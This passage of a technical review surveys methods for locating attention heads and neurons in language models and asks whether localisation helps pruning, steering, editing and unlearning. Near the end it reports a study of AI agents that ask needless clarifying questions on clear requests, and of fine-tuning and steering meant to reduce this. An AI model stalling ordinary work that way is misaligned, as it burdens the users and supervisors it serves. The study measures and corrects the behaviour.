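Let *y*ᵢ be the accuracy with group *i* ablated, and let Φᵢⱼ be 1 if group *i* contains head *j* and 0 otherwise. The fit in step 3 is a Lasso regression, which chooses a baseline β and effects *x*ⱼ to minimise

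(1/2*M*) Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − β − Σⱼ Φᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |*x*ⱼ|

The last term penalises every nonzero effect, so most effects come out as exactly zero.

If only *k* of the *N* heads matter and their effects add up, finding them should in theory take on the order of *k* × log(*N*/*k*) measurements. That is about 27 for five heads among the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B and about 35 for five among 5,120, so the number grows slowly with the size of the model. The formula leaves out a constant factor, and Bair and colleagues treat it only as an informal motivation. In practice, they used 100 or 200 groups. Five greedy rounds over 1,024 heads take about 5,120 runs, roughly 50 times as many as measuring 100 groups.

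They tested six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, programming, swearing and rhyming. The largest drop on mathematics was in Qwen-2.5-7B, where ablating five heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 60.5 percentage points. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by only 1.0 point. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating five selected heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 40.6 points, compared with 6.0 for five random heads. Replacing the selected heads' outputs with their means instead of zeros still lowered it by 36.3 points, so the use of zeros doesn't explain most of the effect. An earlier study of arithmetic had already identified two of these heads, 15.13 and 16.21, and found that each attended to one of the two numbers in a sum.

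The method also returns heads that nearly every task needs. Ablating head 1.29 in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on mathematics by 81.3 points and on the general benchmarks by 37.9. Bair and colleagues exclude such heads by comparing results across several tasks.

They also compared their method with a single sweep and with five greedy rounds in Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how much performance fell when they ablated the five heads that each method found:

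| Skill | Greedy rounds (5,120 runs) | One sweep (1,024 runs) | Random groups (100 or 200 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| Programming | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 |

The greedy rounds produced a more damaging set than the single sweep for all four skills, and for swearing the difference was large. This is good evidence that remeasuring is worth the extra runs, at least for someone who wants to disable a skill.

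These results for random groups are somewhat better than usual. Averaged over several random seeds, the drops were 40.6, 11.7, 80.0 and 18.3. The run counts also leave out the search for good settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 groups with 1%, 2% and 5% of the heads ablated, and keeping the combination whose selected heads do the most damage when ablated. Running all nine combinations from scratch takes 1,800 runs, more than a full sweep of the 1,024 heads.

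The selected heads also vary between runs. With 100 groups, the method found on average only a third of the five heads that a single sweep ranked highest for GSM8K, and with 300 groups about half. Bair and colleagues point out that ablating two heads causes most of the drop in accuracy and that the rest of the top five matter little, so the lists needn't agree. That is reasonable if the purpose is to lower accuracy, but a researcher who wants a list of every head involved can't rely on this method.

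### What random groups can reveal about backups

The regression treats interactions between heads as noise. Take the earlier example of P and its dormant backup Q, where ablating P costs 0.3, ablating Q costs nothing, and ablating both costs 3.0. Suppose each group contains any given head with probability *p*. Among the groups that contain Q, a share *p* also contains P, so

average effect of Q = 2.7 × *p*

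average effect of P = 0.3 + 2.7 × *p*

If each group removes half the heads, Q's average effect is 1.35, which is easy to detect. But a language model hardly works without half its heads, so Bair and colleagues remove between 1% and 5% of them. At 2%, Q's average effect is 0.05.

So few runs cannot estimate even this average. For mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, they used 100 groups of about 20 heads. Each head was in about two groups, and the expected number of groups containing a given pair was 100 × 0.02² = 0.04, so about 96% of pairs were never ablated together. Even in their largest final setting, with 200 groups and 5% of heads removed in each, the expected number was only 0.5.

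Bair and colleagues say they assume additive effects only for the few heads that matter most. Their results show that the method can find heads that have large effects individually, and many skills apparently have such heads. A failure to find them is harder to interpret. On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, no method they tried found heads in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal greatly lowered the score. The knowledge may be spread over many heads, or the important heads may have backups, and testing random groups of this size can't show which explanation is right.

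Testing components in fixed groups can sometimes hint at redundancy with little computation. Kramár and colleagues describe a search that patches whole blocks of components, then individually tests the members of the blocks with the largest effects. If P and Q are in the same block, the block's effect is 3.0, but its members have effects of only 0.3 and 0 when tested separately. A researcher who sees this gap knows to test combinations within the block.

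### Removing half the heads in a few layers

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) searches for interactions directly. Its algorithm draws masks (choices of which parts to remove) uniformly from all subsets, so a typical mask removes half of the components under study, and a quarter of the masks remove both members of any given pair. The paper applies the algorithm to three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B at a time (96 heads) and leaves the rest of the model intact.

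They then train gradient-boosted trees to predict the model's accuracy from the mask. These are many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The trees take less compute to run than the language model, so the algorithm extracts the most important interactions from them instead. It assumes that when several components interact strongly, some smaller subsets of them also have detectable effects, which the trees can find first.

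Redundant components often meet this condition when masks remove half of them. In the earlier example where any one of three components can supply the full 3.0, each matters only if the other two are removed. That happens in a quarter of the masks, so each has an average effect of 0.75. If masks removed 2% of heads, that average would be 0.0012.

Butler and colleagues used the method on history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, to decide which heads to keep when pruning. With 5,000 masks per group of layers, it produced more accurate pruned models than Lasso, which ignores interactions. Interactions also accounted for more of the variation in the last three layers than in the first three, mainly because of interactions within a layer.

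Bair and colleagues report that their method with 300 runs matched ProxySPEX with 500, with drops of 41.1 and 41.9 points on GSM8K. They conclude that they don't need to model interactions. But they gave ProxySPEX only a tenth of its original number of masks and restricted it to layers 14 to 16, which contain the two heads that matter most, while their own method searched the whole model. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for or against modeling interactions. Pruning is a stricter test because it depends on which heads the model can lose at the same time.

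At 5,000 runs per group, covering an 80-layer model in groups of three layers would take about 135,000 runs and would miss every interaction between groups. The name movers and backups in the IOI circuit all happen to be in layers 9 to 11, so one group could contain them. In a larger model, a backup may be further from the head it replaces.

### Averaging over every order of removal

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) avoids the greedy loop's dependence on the order of removal. It scores each component by the average loss from removing it, with every possible order of removal counted equally. This score is the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members.

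For P and Q there are two orders. If P goes first, removing it costs 0.3 and removing Q then costs 2.7. If Q goes first, removing it costs nothing and removing P costs 3.0. The Shapley values are therefore

P: (0.3 + 3.0) ÷ 2 = 1.65

Q: (2.7 + 0) ÷ 2 = 1.35

The method also works on the earlier example, where a greedy loop stops after removing component E. Averaging over all six orders gives 1.95 for E, 0.60 for P and 0.45 for Q. All three values are clearly positive, and they add up to the full 3.0.

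An exact calculation requires measuring the network's performance with every subset of components. Ghorbani and Zou instead remove components in random orders, stopping each run when performance has nearly disappeared, since further removals would change almost nothing. They also keep a confidence interval for each component and take new samples only for those whose place in the top *k* is still uncertain. In a small image network with 2,976 filters (the image-processing counterpart of neurons), ordinary sampling took around 100,000 samples per filter, while the adaptive version took fewer than 10,000 for most filters. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) still uses this sampling scheme because exact values require too much computation.

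In Inception-v3, a larger image network, removing the ten filters with the highest values out of 17,216 lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing the top twenty lowered it to 8%, while removing twenty random filters made no difference.

Language models would need many runs. If each head needed 10,000 samples, GPT-2 small would take 1.44 million runs, about three times as many as testing every triple. A more basic problem is that most of the samples come from badly damaged models. When heads are removed in random order, on average three-quarters of the other heads are gone by the time all three name movers are, including most of the earlier heads that the backups depend on. The average over samples therefore gives little weight to the case that matters most for finding backups, in which the name movers are missing and the rest of the model still works.

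### Estimating ablations from gradients

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, avoids most ablations altogether. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an activation changes slightly. A single backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every component at once. If *a* is a component's activation on the clean prompt and *a*′ its activation on the corrupted one,

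estimated effect = (*a*′ − *a*) × gradient of the output with respect to *a*

For an activation with many numbers, the formula adds up these products. The method takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many components there are. It is a first-order estimate, so it assumes the slope at *a* stays the same all the way to *a*′.

Kramár and colleagues studied when the gradient estimate goes wrong in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One problem is saturation. If a head gives a token nearly all its attention, a small change to the head's query barely changes the attention, so the gradient is close to zero. But the full change to *a*′ may move the attention to a different token. Their variant, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after them. This takes less compute than two extra forward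 passes.

The other problem is that direct and indirect effects can cancel, sometimes because of self-repair. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 2.0 and an indirect effect of −1.9, so its total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 2.0 − 1.995 = 0.005, a twentieth of the true value. AtP\* makes one extra estimate per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values with a small correction. If the whole indirect effect passes through one layer of a 12-layer model, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 2.0, and the average rises to about 0.19.

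After ranking the components, Kramár and colleagues check the estimates by ablating the top-ranked ones. This exposes components that ranked too high, but not those that ranked too low. To look for missed components, they patch random subsets of the rest and calculate an upper limit on the effect any single remaining component could have. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, so it bounds only individual effects and can't rule out backups that stay dormant until other components are ablated.

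### How large are the errors?

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares the estimates with exact patching in models with up to 9 billion parameters. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five components with the largest true effects was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. For IOI it was 18% in GPT-2 small and 20% in Llama-3.1-8B, and for factual statements it was above 40% in every model tested.

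They found that most of the error comes from the way later layers bend the response, not from the patched component itself. The next term in the approximation measures this curvature:

corrected effect = (*a*′ − *a*) × gradient + ½ × (*a*′ − *a*)² × curvature

For Llama-3.1-8B on IOI, this correction lowered the error from 19.8% to 8.4%, and applying it in five smaller steps lowered it to 3.5%. For factual statements in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the correction lowered the error only from 61% to 57%. A single correction can also overshoot when the change in activation is large. In Pythia-410M on IOI, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps lowered it to 18%.

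The correction needs separate backward passes for each head, so the compute it requires again grows with the number of heads. Zhang and Wang avoid most of this compute by correcting only the heads whose curvature term is large relative to the first estimate. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. Head 4.11, for example, ranks seventh by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. The curvature test selected it for correction, which moved it up to 12th.

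*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses real ablations to correct the estimates. On a single prompt, the errors for many components have the same sign, so the paper's method, Guided-AP, measures a small sample of components exactly and shifts all the other estimates by the sample's median error. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time exactly measuring the components with the largest estimates. Each component's error also tends to recur from prompt to prompt, and corrections learned on earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects on factual statements by 75% to 79%.

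All these corrections aim to reproduce what ablating one component would show, so an ideal version would give P and Q the same scores as a single sweep, 0.3 and 0. More accurate estimates of single effects wouldn't have helped much in Gong and colleagues' test with the eight known IOI backups, where exact single-head ablation reached an AUC of only 0.603, compared with 0.650 for attribution patching and 0.665 for AtP\*.

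### Compensation inside the attention softmax

Some compensation happens within a single head, before any later component responds. A head computes a score for each token and turns the scores into attention weights with a softmax, which makes the weights add up to 1. If one weight falls, the others must rise. Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, give an example with three tokens. The weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values that the head would copy from the tokens are 1, 1 and 0:

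| Attention score removed | New weights | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| First | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

Removing either score changes nothing, because the other token supplies the same value. The gradient misses the effect too. The derivative of the output with respect to token *j*'s score is

weight of *j* × (value of *j* − head's output)

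which here is 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. Earlier components that help produce these scores therefore look unimportant, whether the researcher ablates them or uses gradients. When Edin and colleagues removed the two largest scores in heads of Llama-3.2-1B, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects.

Their method, GIM, changes only the backward pass. It recalculates the softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads the weights more evenly. In the example, the third token would get some weight if its score were only moderately low. The head's output would then be slightly below 1, and the derivatives would no longer vanish. GIM also holds all the normalisations fixed, and it halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two variables, to avoid counting their shared effect twice.

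Edin and colleagues tested GIM in seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They removed the highest-ranked components cumulatively and measured how much the output changed, and GIM generally did better than the other gradient methods. Zhang and Wang, however, found that GIM's scores for single heads were further from exact patching than those of plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

These results are compatible because the studies use different standards. GIM is designed to credit components whose effects are hidden by compensation, so it should disagree with single ablations wherever compensation occurs. Removing components cumulatively is a fairer test of whether it does this. But some of the disagreement could be ordinary error, and neither study tests whether GIM finds dormant backups such as those in the IOI circuit. GIM's changes deal with the softmax and normalisation,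 which gives no strong reason to expect it to find a later head that is inactive in the intact model.

### When the single ablation is the misleading measure

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, compared gradients with ablations in small transformers that reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each model had 16 heads and four MLPs. Ye ranked these components once by the size of the gradient with respect to their weights, a common guide for pruning, and once by how much accuracy fell when each was ablated alone. The average rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.72 for reversing but 0.27 for sorting, and in one sorting model it was −0.18.

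Ye calls components with large gradients and small ablation effects "gradient bloats", and those with the opposite pattern "hidden heroes". In the sorting models, most bloats were in the second layer and most heroes in the last. Ablating one bloat lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but ablating a model's bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points.

Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the separate results predict. But the ratio compares the damage from ablating several components with the average damage from ablating one, so it would be above 1 even if the effects were additive. The ten sorting models had 35 bloat heads in total. If Ye ablated all of them in each model, adding up the separate effects would predict a drop of about 11 points, and the real drop was about four times as large.

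The result still points to strong redundancy, and it weakens Ye's claim that the gradient overvalues these components. In the sorting models, ablating the top two bloats lowered accuracy by 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 for the top two heroes. So the components with large gradients mattered, and the single ablations had underestimated them. But the damage varied widely between models, and these networks are tiny. Attribution patching also uses a different gradient and multiplies it by an actual change in activation, so the correlations don't measure its accuracy.

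### Gradients before and after a removal

The most useful shortcut for finding backups may be to keep the second measurement but use less compute for it. Gong and colleagues calculated AtP\* scores in the intact model and again with the three name movers ablated, then ranked the heads by the change. The AUC for the known backups was 0.938, almost the same as the 0.941 of conditional co-ablation. A gradient measured only after the ablation scored 0.767. Comparing the two states therefore mattered much more than whether the scores came from gradients or exact ablations.

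By Kramár and colleagues' accounting, AtP\* takes at most 17 passes per pair of prompts in a 12-layer model. Measuring twice therefore takes about 34 passes, and that count doesn't grow with the number of heads. Conditional co-ablation takes 284 runs, and the saving would be much larger for a model with 5,120 heads. The shortcut needs a chosen answer and a known primary set, and the evidence comes from one circuit in one small model. Damaged models may also be more curved or more saturated than intact ones, so ablating the top candidates exactly would be sensible before trusting the ranking.

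The right method depends on what the researcher already knows. A single sweep or attribution patching is enough to find a bottleneck, and random groups are a good choice when the measure is accuracy on long answers, for which gradients are awkward to use. Backups require measurements in a damaged model. In the table, *N* is the number of components and *L* the number of layers:

| Method | Runs or passes | Main assumption | Typical misses |
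|---|---|---|---|
| Single sweep | *N* runs | Each effect is the same whatever else is missing | Backups, and the components they replace |
| Greedy loop | About *N* × *k* runs | The largest effect is always the best next removal | Pairs that hide each other; later parts of a chain |
| All pairs | *N*(*N* − 1)/2 runs | No interactions among three or more | Groups of three or more that replace one another |
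| Conditional co-ablation | 2 per candidate, plus 2 | The primary set is known | Backups for components outside that set |
| Random groups with Lasso | On the order of *k* × log(*N*/*k*); 100 to 200 in practice, plus tuning | Few components matter and their effects add up | Backups; components with small effects |
| ProxySPEX | 5,000 runs per 96 heads | Large interactions come with detectable smaller ones | Interactions between separate groups of layers |
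| Neuron Shapley | Up to thousands of samples per component | All orders of removal are equally relevant | Backups that need the rest of the model intact |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward passes and 1 backward | The output responds in a straight line | Saturated attention; effects that cancel; backups |
| AtP\* | Up to 2 more forward passes and *L* more backward | The response is nearly straight after the attention softmax | Dormant backups |
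| Curvature correction | At least 2 backward passes per corrected head | The change in activation is not too large | Dormant backups; effects on factual recall |
| GIM | A few passes, with altered gradients | Compensation occurs in softmax and normalisation | Probably dormant backups; exact sizes of single effects |
| AtP\* before and after a removal | Twice the cost of AtP\* | The primary set is known and gradients stay accurate | Backups for components outside that set |

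## Does locating components let us control behaviour?

Many researchers look for a behaviour's components because they want to change the behaviour. Localisation-based control means changing only the located components and leaving the rest of the model alone. The change can take several forms:

| Method | What the researcher does to the located components |
|---|---|
| Pruning | Removes them permanently |
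| Steering | Adds a vector to their outputs while the model runs |
| Editing | Rewrites some of their weights, usually to change one fact |
| Localised fine-tuning | Continues training but lets only their weights change |

Researchers also use localisation for unlearning, which aims to remove particular information from a trained model. *SIMU* (2025) describes the usual approach, which is to identify the units that matter for that information and then update only those units.

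If the located set is too small, the behaviour can survive in the components it leaves out. In the earlier example, component Q takes over when component P is removed, so pruning P alone lowers the logit difference only from 3.0 to 2.7. Pruning too large a set makes the model lose other behaviours as well, because most components contribute to several.

### Five induction heads and their community

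Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, shows both problems for induction, the copying of text that appeared earlier in a prompt. Wang first grouped heads using only the model's weights. For each pair of components, Wang measured how well what the earlier one writes to the residual stream lines up with what the later one reads from it:

coupling = size(*RW*) ÷ (size(*R*) × size(*W*))

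Here *W* is the earlier component's writing matrix, *R* is the later one's reading matrix, and the size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A clustering algorithm then sorted the heads into communities with many strong couplings. Separately, Wang identified each model's five strongest induction heads by where they attend. In GPT-2 small, all five were in one community of 30 heads.

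The test prompts contained 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 again. A model can't predict random tokens the first time, but it can copy them the second time, so the drop in loss from the first block to the second measures copying. Wang replaced the outputs of chosen heads with their averages and recorded how much of this drop disappeared:

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Community without those five | Whole community | Random heads from outside |
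|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 63.5% |

The random sets contain as many heads as the community. A value above 100% means that the model predicted the second block worse than the first.

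Pruning the five recognised induction heads from GPT-2 large would leave more than 96% of its copying ability in place. Removing the rest of the community from the same model, while keeping those five heads, did far more damage. The GPT-Neo result is weak evidence because removing random heads also destroyed most of that model's copying ability.

In Wang's further tests on GPT-2 small, ablating head 4.11, which marks each token with the one before it, destroyed 1.9% of the copying ability. Ablating the community's other 24 non-induction heads destroyed 13.5%, and ablating all 25 destroyed 72.9%. The interaction is therefore 72.9 − 1.9 − 13.5 = 57.5 percentage points, which is strong evidence of redundancy. Induction heads need the marks that heads like 4.11 supply, so the most likely explanation is that several of these heads can supply them. If so, a researcher could switch off most of the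 copying without ablating any induction heads, but only by ablating all the heads that supply the marks.

Ablating the large sets also harms the rest of the model. In GPT-2 small, ablating the five induction heads raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.09, while ablating the whole community raised it by 0.51, which divides the typical probability of the right token by about 1.7. In GPT-2 large, ablating the community raised the loss by 4.8, which divides that probability by about 120, so the model lost much more than its ability to copy. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 heads, or 43% of the total. Ablating the same number of heads outside the community had little effect, so the community clearly matters as a group, but this doesn't show that all 443 heads are necessary.

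Removing a small part of a model can also do broad damage, so the number of parts removed is a poor guide to how specific the effect is. Wang deleted two directions from the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-6.9B, which destroyed 89.5% of the copying ability. It also raised the loss on ordinary text by 8.6, which divides the typical probability of the right token by more than 5,000. In GPT-2 small, deleting two directions destroyed 92.3% of the copying ability, compared with 94.7% for ablating the 30 heads, but raised the loss on ordinary text three times as much.

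### Facts that can be edited in the wrong layer

Even a complete and specific set may not show where to make a change. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of denoising:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the probability of "Seattle".
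2. Add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the probability collapses.
3. Put the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers back at one token position, and record how much of the probability returns.
4. Repeat this for every layer and position, and keep the best result for each layer.

The tracing effect of a layer is the share of the lost probability that returns.

They then used an editing method called ROME to make the model give a false answer. ROME changes one matrix in one MLP layer. They measured success by how far the probability of the false answer rose, as a share of the greatest possible rise:

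rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) ÷ (1 − probability before)

Hase and colleagues tested whether editing works best at the layers where tracing locates a fact, by comparing tracing effects with rewrite scores for 652 facts at nine layers. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

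ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing the true answer and making it more probable. In these tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left over 40% for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

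Tracing helped most when the edit had to produce the right answer from the noised prompt, which is almost the same task as tracing itself. Even then, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers add to the residual stream. They write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Causal tracing would then correctly show where the intact model carries a fact, but not where an edit could put a new one. They still see some use for tracing in editing, since it had already helped researchers choose which token position to edit. Their experiments cover short factual prompts and whole MLP layers, so the result may not extend to attention heads or other kinds of behaviour.

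One reply is that tracing finds the wrong part of the process. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the components that extract an answer for the output from the earlier MLP layers that look the fact up. For facts about athletes, it found the lookup layers with probes, simple classifiers that predict the athlete's sport from the model's activations. It hypothesizes that edits to the lookup layers are more robust. If an edit disables only the extraction components, the fact is still in the residual stream, and other components may be able to extract it. Backup heads cause a similar problem because they can take over when the main heads are disabled.

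### Random heads that steer as well as chosen ones

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar gap between locating components and controlling truthfulness. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Following an earlier method, they trained a probe on each head's output to tell truthful answers from untruthful ones, and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

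The earlier method steers these heads by adding the average difference between their outputs on truthful and untruthful answers. Steering the selected heads outperformed steering 16 random sets of 16 heads (*p* = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). The score was the truthfulness of the model's answers multiplied by their informativeness, so uninformative answers scored low.

This looks like good evidence that the selected heads are special. But the same activations determined both which heads to steer and how to steer them, so the intervention may simply have been poor for other heads. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set. In simplified form, the edit to a layer is

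new stream = old stream + (*a* · *o*) × *Wb*

where *o* contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, *W* is the output projection, and *a* and *b* are vectors that training adjusts to make truthful answers more probable than untruthful ones. To restrict the edit to chosen heads, they set *b* to zero for all the others.

With these trained edits, the 16 selected heads and many of the random sets did about as well as an edit to all heads. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five matched the edit to all heads, although none of the five had an accurate probe. A successful edit therefore shows that a researcher can change truthfulness through a head, but not that the head normally determines it.

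The result is limited evidence against localisation. The other 19 single heads fell short, so the choice of head still made a difference. The selected heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the measure is the probability of fixed answers instead of the quality of new ones. The restriction applied only to *b*, so the strength of even a "single-head" edit could depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. Wang and Veitch chose their heads by probing, which shows what information a head's output contains, and didn't test whether heads chosen by ablation would do better.

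### Neurons for which the choice matters

Editing individual neurons gives localisation more support. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, score neurons by their direct effect on the answer's logit. They change the output vectors of the highest-scoring neurons, about 20 for a typical fact, so that the model gives a new answer. When they edited random neurons instead, the share of successful edits in GPT-J fell from 99.8% to 85.6%, and accuracy on prompts that used another name for the same subject fell from 90.6% to 60.8%. In Llama-3-8B, every edit succeeded with either set of neurons, but accuracy with another name still fell from 89.6% to 79.0%.

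The same test gave a different result for ROME. Without its localisation step, ROME's success rate in Llama-3-8B fell only from 99.4% to 96.1%, while the share of other facts about the subject that stayed correct rose from 41.9% to 55.7%. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' findings. So causal tracing can be a poor guide to editing even if another way of choosing where to edit works well.

The located neurons may have an advantage over random ones partly because they are active on the prompt. Changing a neuron's output vector has no effect on a prompt where the neuron is inactive, and many random neurons are probably nearly inactive on any given prompt. The score is higher for neurons that are active and strongly influence the answer, so high-scoring neurons would be good places to write a new answer even if the model stored the old one elsewhere.

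Pan and colleagues also varied the number of neurons edited per answer token, from one to 20. Editing more neurons generally made the new fact carry over better to other names and to questions that depend on it, but damaged unrelated facts slightly more. No number was best on both counts, so the choice depends on which failure matters more.

### The same corrections in a few layers or in all of them

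*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) compares localised and unrestricted fine-tuning on a failure of AI agents, which is asking needless questions about clear requests. In the test, a user gives an instruction such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and the agent sees three items. It should act if only one item fits and ask if the request is ambiguous. Most of the models studied asked a needless question on more than 80% of the clear requests.

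The team first looked for a direction in the residual stream that separates asking from acting. In five model families, changing the stream along this direction at one layer turned between 72% and 100% of needless questions into actions. The best layer was between 55% and 81% of the way through the model. Random directions at the same layers changed nothing, but the team tested them only with a milder version of the intervention. In four of the five families, this milder version was also much less effective along the real direction.

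They then fine-tuned each model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. One version trained only layers around the located site, and the other trained all layers on the same corrections. In Qwen2.5-3B this meant 3.3 million trainable parameters against 15 million. To pass, a model had to need at most half as many interventions from a simulated supervisor and reduce the supervisor's total workload by at least 50%. It also had to keep nearly all of its legitimate questions and its general abilities. The table shows how many training runs passed:

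| Model | Located layers only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In Qwen, the localised version removed most of the needless questions and kept the legitimate ones. Training all layers removed needless questions about as well, but the model stopped asking 11 to 14 of about 100 legitimate questions and began repeating questions the user had already answered. In the other families, training all layers was usually better. The localised version of Gemma never asked anything, even when the request was ambiguous, and the localised version of Nemo stopped asking 51 to 92 legitimate questions.

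The reason may be that a location where a researcher can flip a decision is too small to hold a rule about when to flip it. When training was limited to a band of three layers in Gemma, it couldn't fit the corrections at all. With eight to twelve layers, the model learned to act every time. It learned to act on clear requests and still ask about ambiguous ones only when the band covered 18 of its 26 layers. In Qwen, eight of 36 layers were enough.

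Zavattari and colleagues tried to predict which models would benefit from localisation. Before testing new families, they wrote down a rule based on how much the asking direction overlapped with a general style direction, and later another based on the depth of the site. Both rules failed. The experiment shows that localised fine-tuning can beat unrestricted fine-tuning, but researchers still have to train both versions to find out which is better. The tasks were very simple, and only five of the 13 families the team considered behaved in a way that allowed the comparison.

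Steering at the same location worked well in Qwen without changing the weights. The intervention acted only when one probe predicted that the model was about to ask a question and another predicted that the request was clear. Over three sets of 200 episodes, failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. A written instruction not to ask unnecessary questions increased the supervisor's interventions in all three sets.

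### Removing heads to improve a task

Removing the right heads can improve a model's performance on a task, whereas pruning usually aims to make a model smaller without harming it. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, searched for such heads in three models with about 3 billion parameters. They ablated each head alone, kept the ten best candidates, and tested every combination of up to three of them. When they ablated the best combination and tested the model on new questions, accuracy rose for all 12 pairs of model and task. The largest gain was on arithmetic in SmolLM3, from 70.4% to 83.5%, and most of the others were between 1 and 3 percentage points.

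Nguyen and colleagues explain how this could happen with a small attention model that has three heads and two tasks. One input number is irrelevant to task A, so its ideal coefficient there is 0. The same number matters for task B, where its ideal coefficient is *a*. The model has to use one coefficient for both tasks, and the best compromise is *a*/2:

| | Coefficient | Squared error on task A | Squared error on task B |
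|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | *a*/2 | *a*²/4 | *a*²/4 |
| After ablating the head | 0 | 0 | *a*² |

This assumes that a single head carries the conflicting number and nothing else that matters. Nguyen and colleagues prove that training from very small random weights concentrates each input number in one head, and that each of the three heads is equally likely to get it. Each task also needs a number of its own. The chance that both tasks' own numbers end up outside the head with the conflicting number is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. In that case, ablating that head makes task A perfect and task B four times worse.

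In this model, the located head controls performance on task A, but only because removing it undoes a compromise that served both tasks. The theory predicts worse performance on some other task, but the reported gains in language models were measured only on the tasks for which the heads were chosen. A user who needs just one ability might accept that, but a general assistant would need to be tested on many other tasks before its heads were removed.

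### Unlearning with a known storage site

It is hard to judge whether an unlearning method changes the right weights, because nobody knows where a normal model stores a piece of information. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this by choosing the location in advance. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, of six groups of invented people. Training on text about a group could change only the 5% of eligible weights randomly assigned to that group. The unlearning methods had to make the models forget the details of three groups and keep those of the other three.

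They then applied three existing methods and checked which weights each one changed. They scored each method by AUC, which here is the chance that a weight from the storage site shows more sign of editing than a weight from elsewhere. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored highest of the three at 0.515, barely above the 0.5 expected from random changes. SimNPO updates the whole model, and it was also the best of the three at stopping the model from producing the addresses. A comparison method restricted to changing weights in the known storage site scored 0.915.

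To test whether the information was really gone, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on other people's details, then asked about each forgotten person up to 200 times. The models again produced many email addresses after unlearning with the two methods that edit selected parts of the model, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after the method that was given the site. This suggests that changing the right weights makes forgetting more durable.

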